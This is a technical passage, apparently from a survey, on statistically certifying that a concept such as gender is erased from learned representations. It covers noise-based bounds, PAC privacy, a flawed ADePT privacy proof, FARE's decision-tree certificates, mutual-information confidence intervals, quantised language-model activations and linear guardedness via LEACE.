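Sampling error also helps the certifier, because it can only raise the expected estimate of W₂², the smallest mean squared distance between matched points in the two populations. Averaging the best sample matchings over all possible samples gives a matching of the populations, and its mean squared distance cannot be less than W₂². One of Xiao and Devadas' algorithms simulates outputs for pairs of secrets, matches the two sets of outputs to minimise the squared distance between them, and sets the noise variance in proportion to the average squared distance plus a safety margin.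 It can certify erasure if the concept is treated as the secret and everything else about a person as randomness.

Replacing one of the n vectors in a class changes the matching cost by at most 4R²/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to functions of many independent samples, then gives a 95% margin of 0.069R² for 10,000 vectors per class. With this margin, the certified W₂ would be 0.26R even if the two samples matched perfectly. Reducing the margin to 0.01R², which corresponds to W₂ = 0.1R, takes about 480,000 vectors per class.

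High dimension is a worse problem, because even samples from identical distributions do not match exactly. Goldfeld and colleagues note that, when the dimension d is large, the squared distance between a sample of size n and its population shrinks only as n^(−2/d). In 50 dimensions, halving the squared distance takes 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as many samples. The certificate remains valid, but the measured distance is mostly sampling error, which the certifier has to add noise to cover. The method therefore suits representations that have few dimensions or whose vectors lie near a much lower-dimensional surface.

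### Why noise defeats the lookup table

Suppose one coordinate of the clean vector is divided into strips of width σ/100, labelled 0 and 1 in turn. The coordinate determines the label, so it leaks 0.693 nats, but a probe trained on too few samples to resolve the strips would find nothing. Adding the noise reduces the leak to at most 0.000025 nats, because every vector has a partner in the other class only σ/100 away. This bound holds whether the pattern arose by accident or because an encoder learned to hide the concept from its adversary.

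Wide strips can still be distinguished after noise is added. A lookup table works as long as its entries are far enough apart to distinguish through the noise, and the channel bound limits the number of such entries to at most roughly exp(R²/(2σ²)). At R = σ that is fewer than two entries, so no table exists. At R = 4σ it is about 3,000, and at R = 10σ it is 5 × 10²¹, far more than 10,000 samples could reveal. In high dimension the ball has room for nearly that many. Noise that is small compared with the vectors therefore barely weakens the impossibility result.

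Goldfeld and colleagues prove a related limit with a similar construction. They fill the space with vectors spaced far enough apart to remain distinguishable after noise is added. They then show that, without further assumptions, any good estimator of the noisy vector's entropy needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Gitiaux and Rangwala's theorem

A certifier can skip W₂ and estimate the TV between the noisy classes directly. Gitiaux and Rangwala do this with a simple auditor. For each class, it places a Gaussian of width σ on every sampled clean vector and averages them, which gives an estimate of the class's noisy density. It then assigns any new vector to the class with the higher estimate. With n₀ and n₁ samples from the two classes, they state that the auditor falls short of the true TV by an average of at most

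2·exp(R²/(2σ²))·(n₀^(−½) + n₁^(−½)).

This bound holds for every distribution of inputs. With 10,000 samples per class, the error is at most 0.066 at R = σ, but at R = 4σ the formula gives about 119, which is useless because TV never exceeds 1. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the bound through R. If each of 50 coordinates is typically as large as σ, then R² is about 50σ², and the exponential factor alone is about 7 × 10¹⁰.

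The printed proof does not support the constant in the exponent. The theorem relies on an upper bound on the chi-squared information between the input and the noisy vector. The proof assumes that the squared distance between two vectors is at most 2R², but it can be 4R² for vectors at opposite ends of the ball. Goldfeld and colleagues correctly bound this information by exp(D²/σ²), where D is the largest distance between two vectors, here 2R. Using this bound changes the factor exp(R²/(2σ²)) to exp(2R²/σ²) and raises the error at R = σ from 0.066 to 0.30.

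In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) object to two other features of the theorem. First, the theorem limits the average error over all the datasets an organisation might have drawn, which gives no assurance about the one it actually drew. Second, R in the original version is the length of the longest vector the network can produce, which is NP-hard to compute, so no efficient general method is known.

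Clipping answers the second objection because it lets the designer choose R. To answer the first, the certifier can compute the TV between the two estimated densities. The true TV exceeds this value by at most the sum of each estimate's TV from its own true density. With the corrected constant, that sum averages at most 0.01·exp(2R²/σ²) for 10,000 samples per class. Replacing one sample changes the sum by at most 1/10,000, so by McDiarmid's inequality, adding 0.017 to the bound on its average bounds the sum with 95% confidence. Both bounds hold only if the designer fixes the encoder before drawing these samples.

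| Noise σ | Largest TV that clipping alone allows | Average error in the theorem as printed | Margin for 95% confidence, corrected constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10R | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 2R | 0.383 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| R | 0.683 | 0.066 | 0.091 |
| R/2 | 0.954 | 0.296 | 30 |
| R/4 | 0.9999 | 119 | 8 × 10¹¹ |

The useful range of σ is therefore narrow. At σ = R, the samples can replace the TV limit of 0.683 with the computed TV plus a margin of 0.091. After perfect erasure, the computed TV would average at most about 0.074, since two finite samples always differ a little. The certificate would then bound the TV at about 0.17 and probe accuracy at about 58%. At σ = R/2, the margin is far above 1, and reducing it to about 0.1 would take a hundred thousand times as many samples, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

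### What the experiments found

Gitiaux and Rangwala trained encoders with this auditor as the penalty and compared them with encoders trained against two kinds of adversarial network. One dataset consisted of points on two three-dimensional spirals, one for each group. The other, DSprites, contains small images of simple shapes, and the concept was the shape. They then trained a new network to predict the concept and compared the gap it found between groups with the gap the auditor had reported. The figures are medians of 100 runs.

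| Data and method | Reconstruction error | Gap found by the auditor | Gap found by the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals, first adversary | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Spirals, second adversary | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Spirals, noise | 1.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Shapes, first adversary | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Shapes, second adversary | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Shapes, noise | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The adversaries missed almost the entire leak. The noise method's auditor underestimated it by only 0.05 or 0.06, but it did so on both datasets, so its estimate also needs the margin. The effect on usefulness depended on the dataset. Noise left the reconstruction of the shapes as good as before, but it raised the error on the spirals at least thirteenfold.

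With gender as the concept, the auditor underestimated the leak on Adult and Heritage Health when there was little noise. With more noise, its estimate exceeded the gap that any of the new networks found. For predicting income on Adult, the noisy representations did somewhat worse than the adversarial ones when the permitted gap was small and somewhat better when it was larger.

The theorem probably gives no useful guarantee for that income experiment. The noise level σ was 0.015, and with Adult's training set the printed formula gives an error below 1 only if every clean vector is shorter than about 0.04. The researchers chose σ by checking that the auditor's estimates were similar on training and test data. The evidence for erasure is again that trained networks failed to find more leakage.

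### How much noise a network tolerates

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) adds noise inside the network to measure how much information a hidden layer retains about the input. In a deterministic network, that quantity is either infinite or constant. Earlier researchers had avoided the problem by rounding the activations into bins before measuring. For one small network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true value was always log 4,096, or 8.3 nats, but the binned estimates rose and fell during training depending on how tightly the activations clustered.

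*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that is part of the network from noise that researchers add only when they measure. This distinction matters for a certificate because if a company computes a leakage bound on noisy vectors but releases the clean ones, the bound does not apply to the released vectors.

In the noisy networks, every hidden neuron adds Gaussian noise to its output, in training as well as in use. Goldfeld and colleagues trained four-layer networks of this kind to recognise handwritten digits:

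| Noise per neuron | Validation errors, average of eight runs |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Noise of 0.1 barely increased the network's errors, but it puts almost no useful limit on leakage. If a neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, the channel bound at that noise level is 2.3 nats per neuron, more than three times the entropy of a balanced binary concept. At 0.5, where the network made 44 times as many errors as without noise, the bound is still 0.8 nats per neuron. These networks had no erasure step, so the noise alone would have had to hide the concept.

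Estimating the information accurately, instead of bounding it, again requires too many samples. Goldfeld and colleagues prove that their estimator's average error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, but with a constant that grows exponentially with the width of the layer. In one experiment, guaranteeing an error of 0.8 nats would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result. That is reasonable for studying how networks learn, but an error of 0.8 nats is larger than the entropy of any binary concept, which is at most about 0.69 nats.

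### Fitting the noise to the data

Xiao and Devadas developed PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy to protect the data that goes into a computation, such as a model's training set. The user sets a limit v on the mutual information between the secret data and the output. This limits how often any attack can succeed, whatever the attacker wants to learn. With a limit of 1 nat, for example, an attacker who could identify someone's record 1% of the time by guessing can succeed at most 36% of the time after seeing the output.

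To find the right noise, their main algorithm runs the computation many times on fresh random data and estimates the covariance of the outputs. It then gives each principal direction its own amount of noise. If the variances of the outputs along these directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the noise variance along direction i is

√λᵢ · (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …)/(2v).

Substituting this into the channel bound gives a value of at most v. Suppose the outputs have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in each of 99 others. For v = ½, the fitted noise has an expected squared length of 4.0. Noise of equal size in every direction would need an expected squared length of 101 to satisfy the same simple bound.

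Limiting leakage to 1 nat for the average of a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, took noise of typical length 0.28, compared with 17.7 under a worst-case privacy analysis. In another test, Xiao and Devadas trained a small network on a random half of 70,000 handwritten digits and released its 24,790 weights with noise of length 3.7. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%.

The loss of accuracy looks small partly because the limit is loose. A limit of 1 nat certifies nothing about a concept whose entropy is 0.693 nats. Since the noise length grows as 1/√v, a limit of 0.01 nats would take ten times as much noise, and Xiao and Devadas do not report accuracy at that level. The main algorithm also hides everything about the input, so it adds the most noise where the vectors vary most, which may well be where the useful information is.

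The theorem gives the number of simulations sufficient for its confidence statement only up to a universal constant. The paper does not give the constant's value, so a certifier cannot calculate how many simulations to run. The matching algorithm has explicit constants, but it adds equal noise in every direction. For the CIFAR-10 average, it needed a noise length of 3.94, fourteen times the length the main algorithm needed.

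*Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) presents the calibration as a way to avoid worst-case analysis, because the algorithm treats the computation as a black box. However, the algorithm must be able to simulate the secret. An organisation can do this by drawing random subsets of its own records, but the guarantee then covers only people drawn from those records.

### An error in a published privacy proof

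Bounds of this kind are easy to get wrong. ADePT, a system that researchers at Amazon Alexa published in 2021, rewrites a sentence to protect its author. It encodes the sentence as a vector, clips the vector to length C, adds Laplace noise and decodes the result into a new sentence. The designers claimed ε-differential privacy, which here means that changing the input sentence can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε.

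Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, showed that the claim is false. Laplace noise must be scaled to the largest possible ℓ₁ distance between two clipped vectors, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. The designers clipped vectors to a Euclidean length of at most C and took the largest ℓ₁ distance to be 2C. But in two dimensions, the vectors (⅔C, ⅔C) and (−⅔C, −⅔C) both have length 0.94C, so clipping doesn't change them, and their ℓ₁ distance is 8C/3, which is more than 2C.

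In n dimensions the correct value is 2C√n. The ADePT paper does not give n, but for typical values between 32 and 1,024 the noise was too small by a factor of about 6 to 32. At n = 1,024, a stated ε of 1 is really 32, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 8 × 10¹³. In Habernal's simulation of random vectors, almost every pair exceeded the assumed limit at 32 dimensions.

ADePT can be repaired simply by clipping the ℓ₁ length or using the correct distance. Either change requires much more noise, so Habernal expects the published results on usefulness to get worse. *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022) later attacked a reimplementation of ADePT and confirmed that its privacy loss increases sharply with dimension.

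The same mistake is easy to make with the Gaussian bounds. If a programmer clips each *coordinate* to between −R and R instead of clipping the vector's length, the vector can be as long as R√d. The leakage bound is then d times too small, so with 768 dimensions, a certificate of 0.01 nats should be 7.7 nats.

### Conditions of use

The bounds assume independent noise for each vector. If the same noise is added to two people's vectors, subtracting one vector from the other cancels the noise and reveals the exact difference between the clean vectors. The bounds also assume that the recipient can't reproduce the noise, for instance by learning the seed of the random number generator.

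A recipient who collects T copies of the same vector, each with fresh noise, can average them and reduce the noise by a factor of √T, so the bound on leakage grows by a factor of T. At σ = 10R, a hundred copies are as informative as a single copy at σ = R, and the best possible probe accuracy rises from 54% to 84%. The organisation can avoid this by storing the first noisy copy and sending it again. But if the person edits their biography, the vector changes and the organisation has to draw new noise, which increases the bound again.

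Releases with independent noise together leak at most the sum of their individual leaks about the whole input. Xiao and Devadas warn that the total can be larger, but not in this case. For the concept alone, the total can exceed the sum, as with the two signs in the XOR example, so a certifier who uses the distance bound must apply it to all the releases joined into one vector.

A language model makes a release with every token, or word fragment, it produces. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a single secret, drawn once, influences all of these releases. With earlier methods, either the total leakage in that setting grew with the square of the number of releases, or the noise had to be raised to a worst-case level. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) proves that total leakage grows only linearly, even when an adversary chooses each query after seeing the previous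 answers. The mechanism tracks what the adversary could have inferred so far and sets the next noise level accordingly. Both papers protect secrets that influence a model's outputs. Linear growth is still demanding for erasure, because a limit of 0.01 nats over a thousand tokens leaves 0.00001 nats per token.

The same issue arises for activations inside a language model, which computes a vector for every token of its input. For a paragraph of 100 tokens, the joined vector can have a norm of 10R, where R is the clipping limit for one token. Certifying a bound of 0.01 nats from clipping alone would then require σ = 71R.

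The noise also has to be on every path from the input to the recipient. If a designer adds it only to the last token's vector in one layer, later layers can still use the clean vectors of the other tokens, and the model's answer may reveal what the noisy vector hides. Anything released alongside Z, such as the original text or a log of activations from an earlier layer, may also reveal it.

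## Restricting the representation to a finite set of values

An encoder with only k possible outputs limits a lookup table to k entries, whereas noise blurs the entries. If k is small and the sample contains thousands of people, each common value of Z appears many times, and the certifier can count how many people with that value belong to each class. Each count is like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a coin with unknown bias, for which exact confidence intervals exist for any bias. The encoder can be deterministic, and, unlike with Fair Normalizing Flows, the certifier doesn't need to know the input density.

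The best probe is a table with k entries that assigns each value to the class in which it is relatively more common.

### From a decision tree to a certificate

Jovanović and colleagues built FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders) on this idea. Its encoder is a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the person is older than 24, to sort each record into one of k leaves, or cells. All records in a cell get the same representation, which consists of the median or most common value of each feature among the training records in that cell.

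To choose each question, FARE uses the Gini impurity 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class in a cell. It is 0 if everyone in the cell belongs to one class and ½ if the classes are equal. The tree picks the split with the lowest average value of

(1 − γ)·Gini(task) + γ·(½ − Gini(concept)),

which favours cells that separate the task labels but mix the concept classes. Splitting a cell can never raise the average impurity of the concept, so the second term is smallest when every cell has the same mix as the population. The designer sets γ to choose between accuracy and fairness.

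The certificate is an upper bound on TV, and therefore on the parity gap of any classifier. TV equals 2·BA − 1, where BA is the best probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. For a finite representation,

BA = Σ p(zᵢ) · max( qᵢ(0)/(2q(0)), qᵢ(1)/(2q(1)) ),

where p(zᵢ) is the share of people in cell i, qᵢ(y) is the share of class y within that cell, and q(y) is its share of the population. FARE bounds these quantities in three steps, with a total error probability of 5%:

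1. **Base rates.** It computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, for each class's share of the population. This step can reuse the training data because the shares don't depend on the encoder. Its error probability is 0.5%.
2. **Cells.** On held-out data, it computes the same kind of interval for the class shares in every cell. By the union bound, dividing an error probability of 4% among the k cells makes all the intervals hold together. Taking the worst end of each interval gives an upper limit tᵢ for the cell's term in the sum.
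3. **Average.** On a third set of n people, it averages the limits tᵢ and adds a Hoeffding margin of (t_max − t_min)·√(log 200/(2n)), with an error probability of 0.5%.

If the result is S, the certificate is 2S − 1.

### An example with ten cells

Suppose gender is balanced and each of the three datasets has 10,000 people, with 1,000 in each of ten cells. Six cells contain 500 women and 500 men, two contain 600 women and 400 men, and two contain 400 women and 600 men. The measured TV is 0.08.

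The first step shows that each gender makes up at least 48.6% of the population, so the factor 1/(2q) is at most 1.029. The second step limits the larger group's share to 54.6% in the even cells and 64.4% in the others. Multiplying by 1.029 gives limits of 0.562 and 0.663, which average 0.602. Adding the Hoeffding margin of 0.002 gives 0.604, so no probe can exceed 60.4% accuracy, and the certificate is 2 × 0.604 − 1 = 0.208.

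Most of the slack comes from the second step, which assumes that every cell is at the worst end of its interval at once. A simpler argument avoids that assumption. Sampling error can only raise the expected value of the measured TV, because TV is a sum of absolute differences. With 5,000 people in each class, replacing one of them changes the measured TV by at most 1/5,000. McDiarmid's inequality then gives a 95% margin of 0.024, so a single dataset of 10,000 people certifies a TV of at most 0.104. The margin doesn't depend on k, but extra cells raise the measured TV because more of them differ between the classes by chance.

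The cell intervals also bound mutual information directly. In a cell where the larger group's share is at most 64.4%, at least 0.651 nats of uncertainty about gender remain, and in an even cell at least 0.689. Averaging, subtracting from log 2 and adding a Hoeffding margin gives

I(Y;Z) ≤ 0.020 nats.

Converting the certificate of 0.208 with I ≤ TV·H(Y) would give 0.144 nats, seven times as much. The converted bound is larger because it must also hold when Z fully reveals the gender of some people, a case the cell counts rule out.

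### What FARE achieved

On the Health records, with age over 60 as the concept, Jovanović and colleagues describe a representation on which a classifier reached 79.3% accuracy with a measured parity gap of 26.2%. The certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1%. They then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to predict age, and none had a gap above that bound.

For a balanced concept, a TV of 0.391 limits mutual information to 0.27 nats and probe accuracy to 69.6%. About 35% of the Health records belong to one age group and 65% to the other, which lowers the mutual information limit to 0.25 nats. This guarantee covers every classifier, but it is much too weak to show that age has been erased.

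Certificates were smaller on Californian census records, where the task was to predict high income and the concept was sex. Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of cells under three settings, from one that strongly favoured fairness to one that favoured accuracy:

| Setting | Maximum number of cells | Income accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
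| Fair | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Accurate | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accurate | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The certificate of 0.028 limits leakage to 0.02 nats and probe accuracy to about 51%, while income accuracy is still almost ten points higher than it would be from always guessing the larger class. The certificates grow with the number of cells, partly because each cell has fewer people. Some of the growth may also come from real leakage, since the measured gap comes from a classifier trained to predict income, not sex.

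Across all settings, FARE's most accurate representations came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original records, but the certificates were looser at high accuracy. Training took about three seconds, compared with 19 to 57 minutes for four other methods. Jovanović and colleagues also certified cells made by k-means, a standard clustering method. These certificates were valid but much worse, because k-means does not use the concept to form clusters.

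As with any held-out test, someone who tries a hundred settings and releases the one with the best certificate should divide the 5% error probability by a hundred. Jovanović and colleagues took the Health example from the best results of such a search, so the 95% confidence does not strictly apply to it, although the slack in the bound may well compensate.

The main drawback appears when customers use the representation for new tasks. On five medical predictions that the encoder was not trained for, representations with a measured gap of at most 0.20 had certificates between 0.48 and 0.73. Limiting the measured gap to 0.05 lowered the certificate to 0.12 on three of the tasks, but accuracy was only 63.0% to 69.5%. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) gives reference figures for its version of the same data. On these three tasks,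 FARE's accuracy was only 1.0 to 1.6 points above always guessing the larger class, while a classifier using the original features reached 78% to 79%.

Pouget and colleagues explain why tests on a single task hide this problem. If researchers judge a representation only by how well it predicts income, they can replace it with the income prediction itself, a single bit, without changing the measured accuracy or fairness. Only four classifiers can take a single bit as input, so the bit's worst parity gap is easy to estimate, but the bit is useless for almost any other task.

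Luo and colleagues also tested FARE. Its certificates were often several times larger than the target parity gap, and it produced the same certificate for several different targets. Their own method met smaller targets with better predictions, but its guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, which FARE's does not.

### Five requirements for a practical certificate

Jovanović and colleagues require a practical certificate to meet five conditions:

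1. It holds with high probability for the dataset that the certifier actually has, not just on average over possible datasets.
2. It holds at the actual sample size, not just in the limit of infinite data.
3. It makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data.
4. It covers every classifier that someone could train on the representation.
5. Someone has computed it on real data and obtained a parity gap below 1, the largest possible value.

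By their account, no earlier method meets all five. Gitiaux and Rangwala's theorem fails the first, and Fair Normalizing Flows fails the third. The methods of Moyer et al., Song et al. and Gupta et al. optimise estimates of their bounds without accounting for the estimation error.

The fifth condition is too weak for erasure. A certificate of 0.73 meets it, but a probe could still predict a balanced concept correctly 86.5% of the time.

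### Confidence intervals for mutual information

Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, derived a distribution-free interval for any two variables with finitely many values. They start with the table of joint frequencies, which has 2k entries for a binary concept. With probability at least 1 − α, the absolute differences between the observed and true frequencies add up to at most

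ε = √( (2/n) · log( (2^(2k) − 2)/α ) ).

The number 2^(2k) appears because the bound has to hold for every possible group of table entries. Stefani and colleagues then work out how far each entropy in I(Y;Z) = H(Y) + H(Z) − H(Y,Z) can move when the frequencies change by ε. For a binary concept, the true mutual information is within

(ε/2)·log( (2k − 1)(k − 1) ) + 3h(ε/2)

of the value computed from the sample, as long as ε is at most 1. As before, h is the binary entropy.

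The table compares this margin with the cell-by-cell bound from the ten-cell example, for cells that are equally common and evenly split. Ordinary sampling imbalances would raise the cell-by-cell figures, but usually by less than a factor of two. A dash means the margin exceeds 0.693 nats, so it is useless.

| Values k | Stefani and colleagues, n = 10,000 | Cell by cell, n = 10,000 | Stefani and colleagues, n = 1,000,000 | Cell by cell, n = 1,000,000 |
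|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.0005 | 0.039 | 0.000005 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.004 | 0.075 | 0.00004 |
| 100 | – | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | – | 0.53 | – | 0.009 |

Both bounds widen as k grows, but the general interval is far wider from the start because it treats the three entropies separately and allows each to take its worst value. Their errors largely cancel when Y and Z are almost independent. The cell-by-cell bound is narrower because it uses the fact that mutual information grows only with the square of a small imbalance.

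Stefani and colleagues say their intervals are not particularly tight, and give an improved version that uses the observed frequencies. In one example with 100,000 samples and a true mutual information of 0.073 nats, the upper end of the simple interval is 0.177 nats and that of the improved one is 0.109 nats.

One can also apply the method to a continuous variable by sorting its values into bins, but then only the lower end of the interval remains valid for the original variable. By the data-processing inequality, the bins may contain less information than the original variable, so the upper end holds only if customers receive the bin and not the original value.

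### Perfect erasure and the privacy funnel

A finite representation also lets us calculate how much useful information must be lost when a concept is erased. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* measures usefulness by I(X;Z), where X is now the original vector, and examines how large it can be under perfect erasure, when I(Y;Z) = 0. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) notes that privacy researchers call this condition perfect privacy, and fairness researchers call it a zero parity gap.

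If the eraser computes Z from X alone, the identity I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y) then gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) ≤ H(X|Y).

For the list of 400,000 equally likely biographies, H(X) is 12.9 nats and H(X|Y) is 12.2. Perfect erasure of gender therefore has to remove, in principle, only 0.7 nats, the entropy of gender.

The privacy funnel describes what happens if the user wants to keep more than that. It is the smallest possible leakage I(Y;Z) among representations that keep at least u nats about X, and it satisfies

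max(0, u − H(X|Y)) ≤ smallest leakage ≤ u·I(X;Y)/H(X).

The lower limit follows from the same identity and means that every nat kept beyond H(X|Y) leaks at least one nat about the concept. An organisation can reach the upper limit by releasing the original vector for a randomly chosen fraction u/H(X) of people and a blank for everyone else.

The paper constructs its erasers assuming that X, Y and Z each have finitely many values and that the classes have disjoint supports, meaning that no vector occurs in more than one class. The eraser receives only the vector as input, but because the supports are disjoint, the vector determines the class.

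Suppose women have the vectors x₁ and x₂, men have x₃ and x₄, and all four are equally common. The eraser sends x₁ and x₃ to z₁, and x₂ and x₄ to z₂. Z is then independent of gender and retains all the information that distinguishes people of the same gender. This works whenever the classes have the same list of probabilities, in any order.

If the lists differ, the eraser has to use randomness. For instance, if men's two vectors have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, it can send the more common one to z₁ five times out of seven and otherwise to z₂, and always send the other to z₂. Both outputs then have probability ½. The general method looks for the random assignment that preserves the most information. Finding it is NP-hard, so the paper uses a fast approximation. Erasure is still perfect if the probabilities are right, but some useful information is lost.

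Reaching the limit H(X|Y) does not guarantee a useful representation, because I(X;Z) does not depend on what the vectors mean. Suppose there are 28 equally common occupations, independent of gender, and the eraser pairs women's and men's vectors at random. A typical output might then stand for either a female nurse or a male lawyer. Someone who sees only Z can name the occupation correctly about 52% of the time with this eraser, and 100% of the time with one that pairs people in the same occupation, even though both erasers keep the maximum of H(X|Y) nats.

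### When almost no vector repeats

On artificial three-dimensional data, the method reached the theoretical limit when the classes had equal distributions, and no leakage was measured. On real data, it was used to erase gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from embeddings of online comments. The comment embeddings, which the paper describes as GPT-4 representations, came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and have 3,072 dimensions. In these tests, the method leaked less than all the others tested, including KRaM, and retained about as much information as other nonlinear methods. Toxicity classifiers that used the erased comment embeddings depended less on religion and lost little accuracy.

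These leakage figures come from a scikit-learn neural network with default settings, so they are lower bounds. The theorem guarantees exactly zero leakage only if the eraser is given the true probability of every vector in every class. In the experiments, the researchers estimated these probabilities with a kernel density model.

The paper argues that treating embeddings as a finite set is reasonable because English has finitely many words. This is convincing for word vectors. If a company publishes one erased vector for each word on a fixed list, the list is the whole population, so anyone can calculate the leakage exactly by going through it.

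The argument fails for comments because almost every comment is new. The number of possible embeddings is finite, but far too large to estimate their probabilities from a sample. If a sample contains 5,000 comments from each of two religions and none repeats, each observed vector has a frequency of 1/5,000 in its class. The two lists of frequencies are then identical, so pairing the vectors of the two classes at random erases religion perfectly from the *sample*. This would be true whatever the population looked like, and it does not determine how the eraser should treat a comment outside the sample.

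The assumption of disjoint supports also matters for a new comment, because the eraser must first classify the comment. If it chooses the wrong class, it applies the wrong map. MUtE has the same problem. How close an eraser comes to the limit H(X|Y) also cannot be determined from samples, because McAllester and Stratos proved a cap on the entropy that can be certified from them.

### Quantising the activations of a language model

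Quantising any network's output restricts it to a finite set of values by replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. *Privacy for Fairness* (2024) trains a neural encoder with k outputs in this way to learn fair representations. Counting works for such an encoder as it does for a tree.

Language models can stay fairly accurate under heavy quantisation. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, fine-tuned models so that parts of each layer output the sum of a few vectors from a codebook of 10,000. With eight vectors per attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, a model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 46.7% of the time. The same model without quantisation scored 50.5%, and an unquantised model with 160 million parameters scored 46.8%.

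The number of possible outputs depends on how many codes are active at once:

| Output | Bits | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 | 10,000 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 | about 10²⁴² |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 | about 10⁴⁹³² |

A certifier could handle a representation consisting of a single code. If all 10,000 codes were equally common and evenly split, certifying 0.01 nats cell by cell would take about 11 million labelled examples. Uneven use would reduce that number, because rarely used codes contribute little to the average, and Tamkin and colleagues found that a few codes accounted for most of the use. But if the representation used eight codes at once and all combinations were equally likely, even 50 trillion examples might contain hardly any repeated combinations.

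*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) splits a vector into S segments and quantises each with its own codebook of N entries. A certifier would have to count all N^S combinations rather than certify each code separately, because two codes could hold the two signs of the XOR example. It would also have to treat the codes of all the tokens in a text jointly.

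In both models, information can also bypass the codes. Tamkin and colleagues leave the residual stream, the main channel between layers, unquantised. In the 2026 model, the codes are targets for prediction, and later layers still receive the continuous vectors.

The method is more promising for an organisation that releases one code per document. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) learned codebooks for the hidden vectors of frozen language models, using about as much compute as k-means. They wanted codes that people could interpret, so the codes might well reveal gender, as FARE's k-means cells revealed sex. But an organisation could first erase the concept with a method such as Simai and colleagues', then quantise the result and count the codes.

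For the biographies, 100 cells and the roughly 98,000 test examples would be enough for a strong certificate. If erasure had worked perfectly and the cells were equally common, the measured TV would average about 0.025 by chance alone, and the 95% margin would add 0.008. The upper bound on any probe's balanced accuracy would then be about 52%. However, 100 cells can carry at most 4.6 nats about each biography, which is enough in principle to identify one of 28 occupations but very little else.

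## Certifying that no probe in a given family can recover the concept

A full activation vector from a language model takes far too many values to count, and noise strong enough to hide the concept from every attack usually makes the vector useless. An organisation that wants to release the vector intact can still certify the weaker claim that no probe of a stated kind, such as a linear classifier, can recover the concept.

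### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a limited observer can learn. The observer may use only probes from a family V. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach,

H_V(Y|Z) = inf E[−log q(Y|Z)] over all q in V,

and V-information is the improvement over the best constant guess:

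I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

Every family must include probes that ignore Z, so V-information is never negative. If one of these probes always predicts the true class proportions, V-information is the highest lower bound on I(Y;Z) that any probe in the family can give. It equals I(Y;Z) when the family contains every possible function.

In the Gaussian example, the true posterior is a linear probe with logit 2z, so linear V-information equals the full mutual information of 0.337 nats. In the XOR example, linear V-information is zero, but appending the product of the signs to the vector raises it to 0.693 nats.

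V-information therefore violates the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because decrypting a message adds no Shannon information but makes the message usable. However, it limits what a certificate covers. If a recipient transforms the vectors before probing them, a bound on V-information applies only if the transformation and the probe combined belong to V.

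A linear rule can still score 75% on XOR, so the conversions from nats to accuracy fail too. Here, "no better than a constant guess" refers to loss, not accuracy.

### Equal class means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found in *LEACE* that no linear probe beats the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. They call this property linear guardedness, and it holds for every loss that is convex in the probe's output.

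Suppose the class means are equal, and take any linear probe. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss at its average output for that class. Because the probe is linear, that average is its output at the class mean, which is the same for every class. The probe therefore does no better than one that always gives this output.

Conversely, suppose no linear probe beats a constant guess on cross-entropy. The best constant guess gives each class i its share pᵢ of the population. At this guess, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights for class i must be zero. It equals

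pᵢ·( E[Z] − E[Z|Y = i] ),

so every class mean equals the overall mean.

To guard a concept linearly, it is enough to remove the directions in which the class means differ. There is one such direction for a binary concept and at most k − 1 for k classes. Many linear maps do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least on average:

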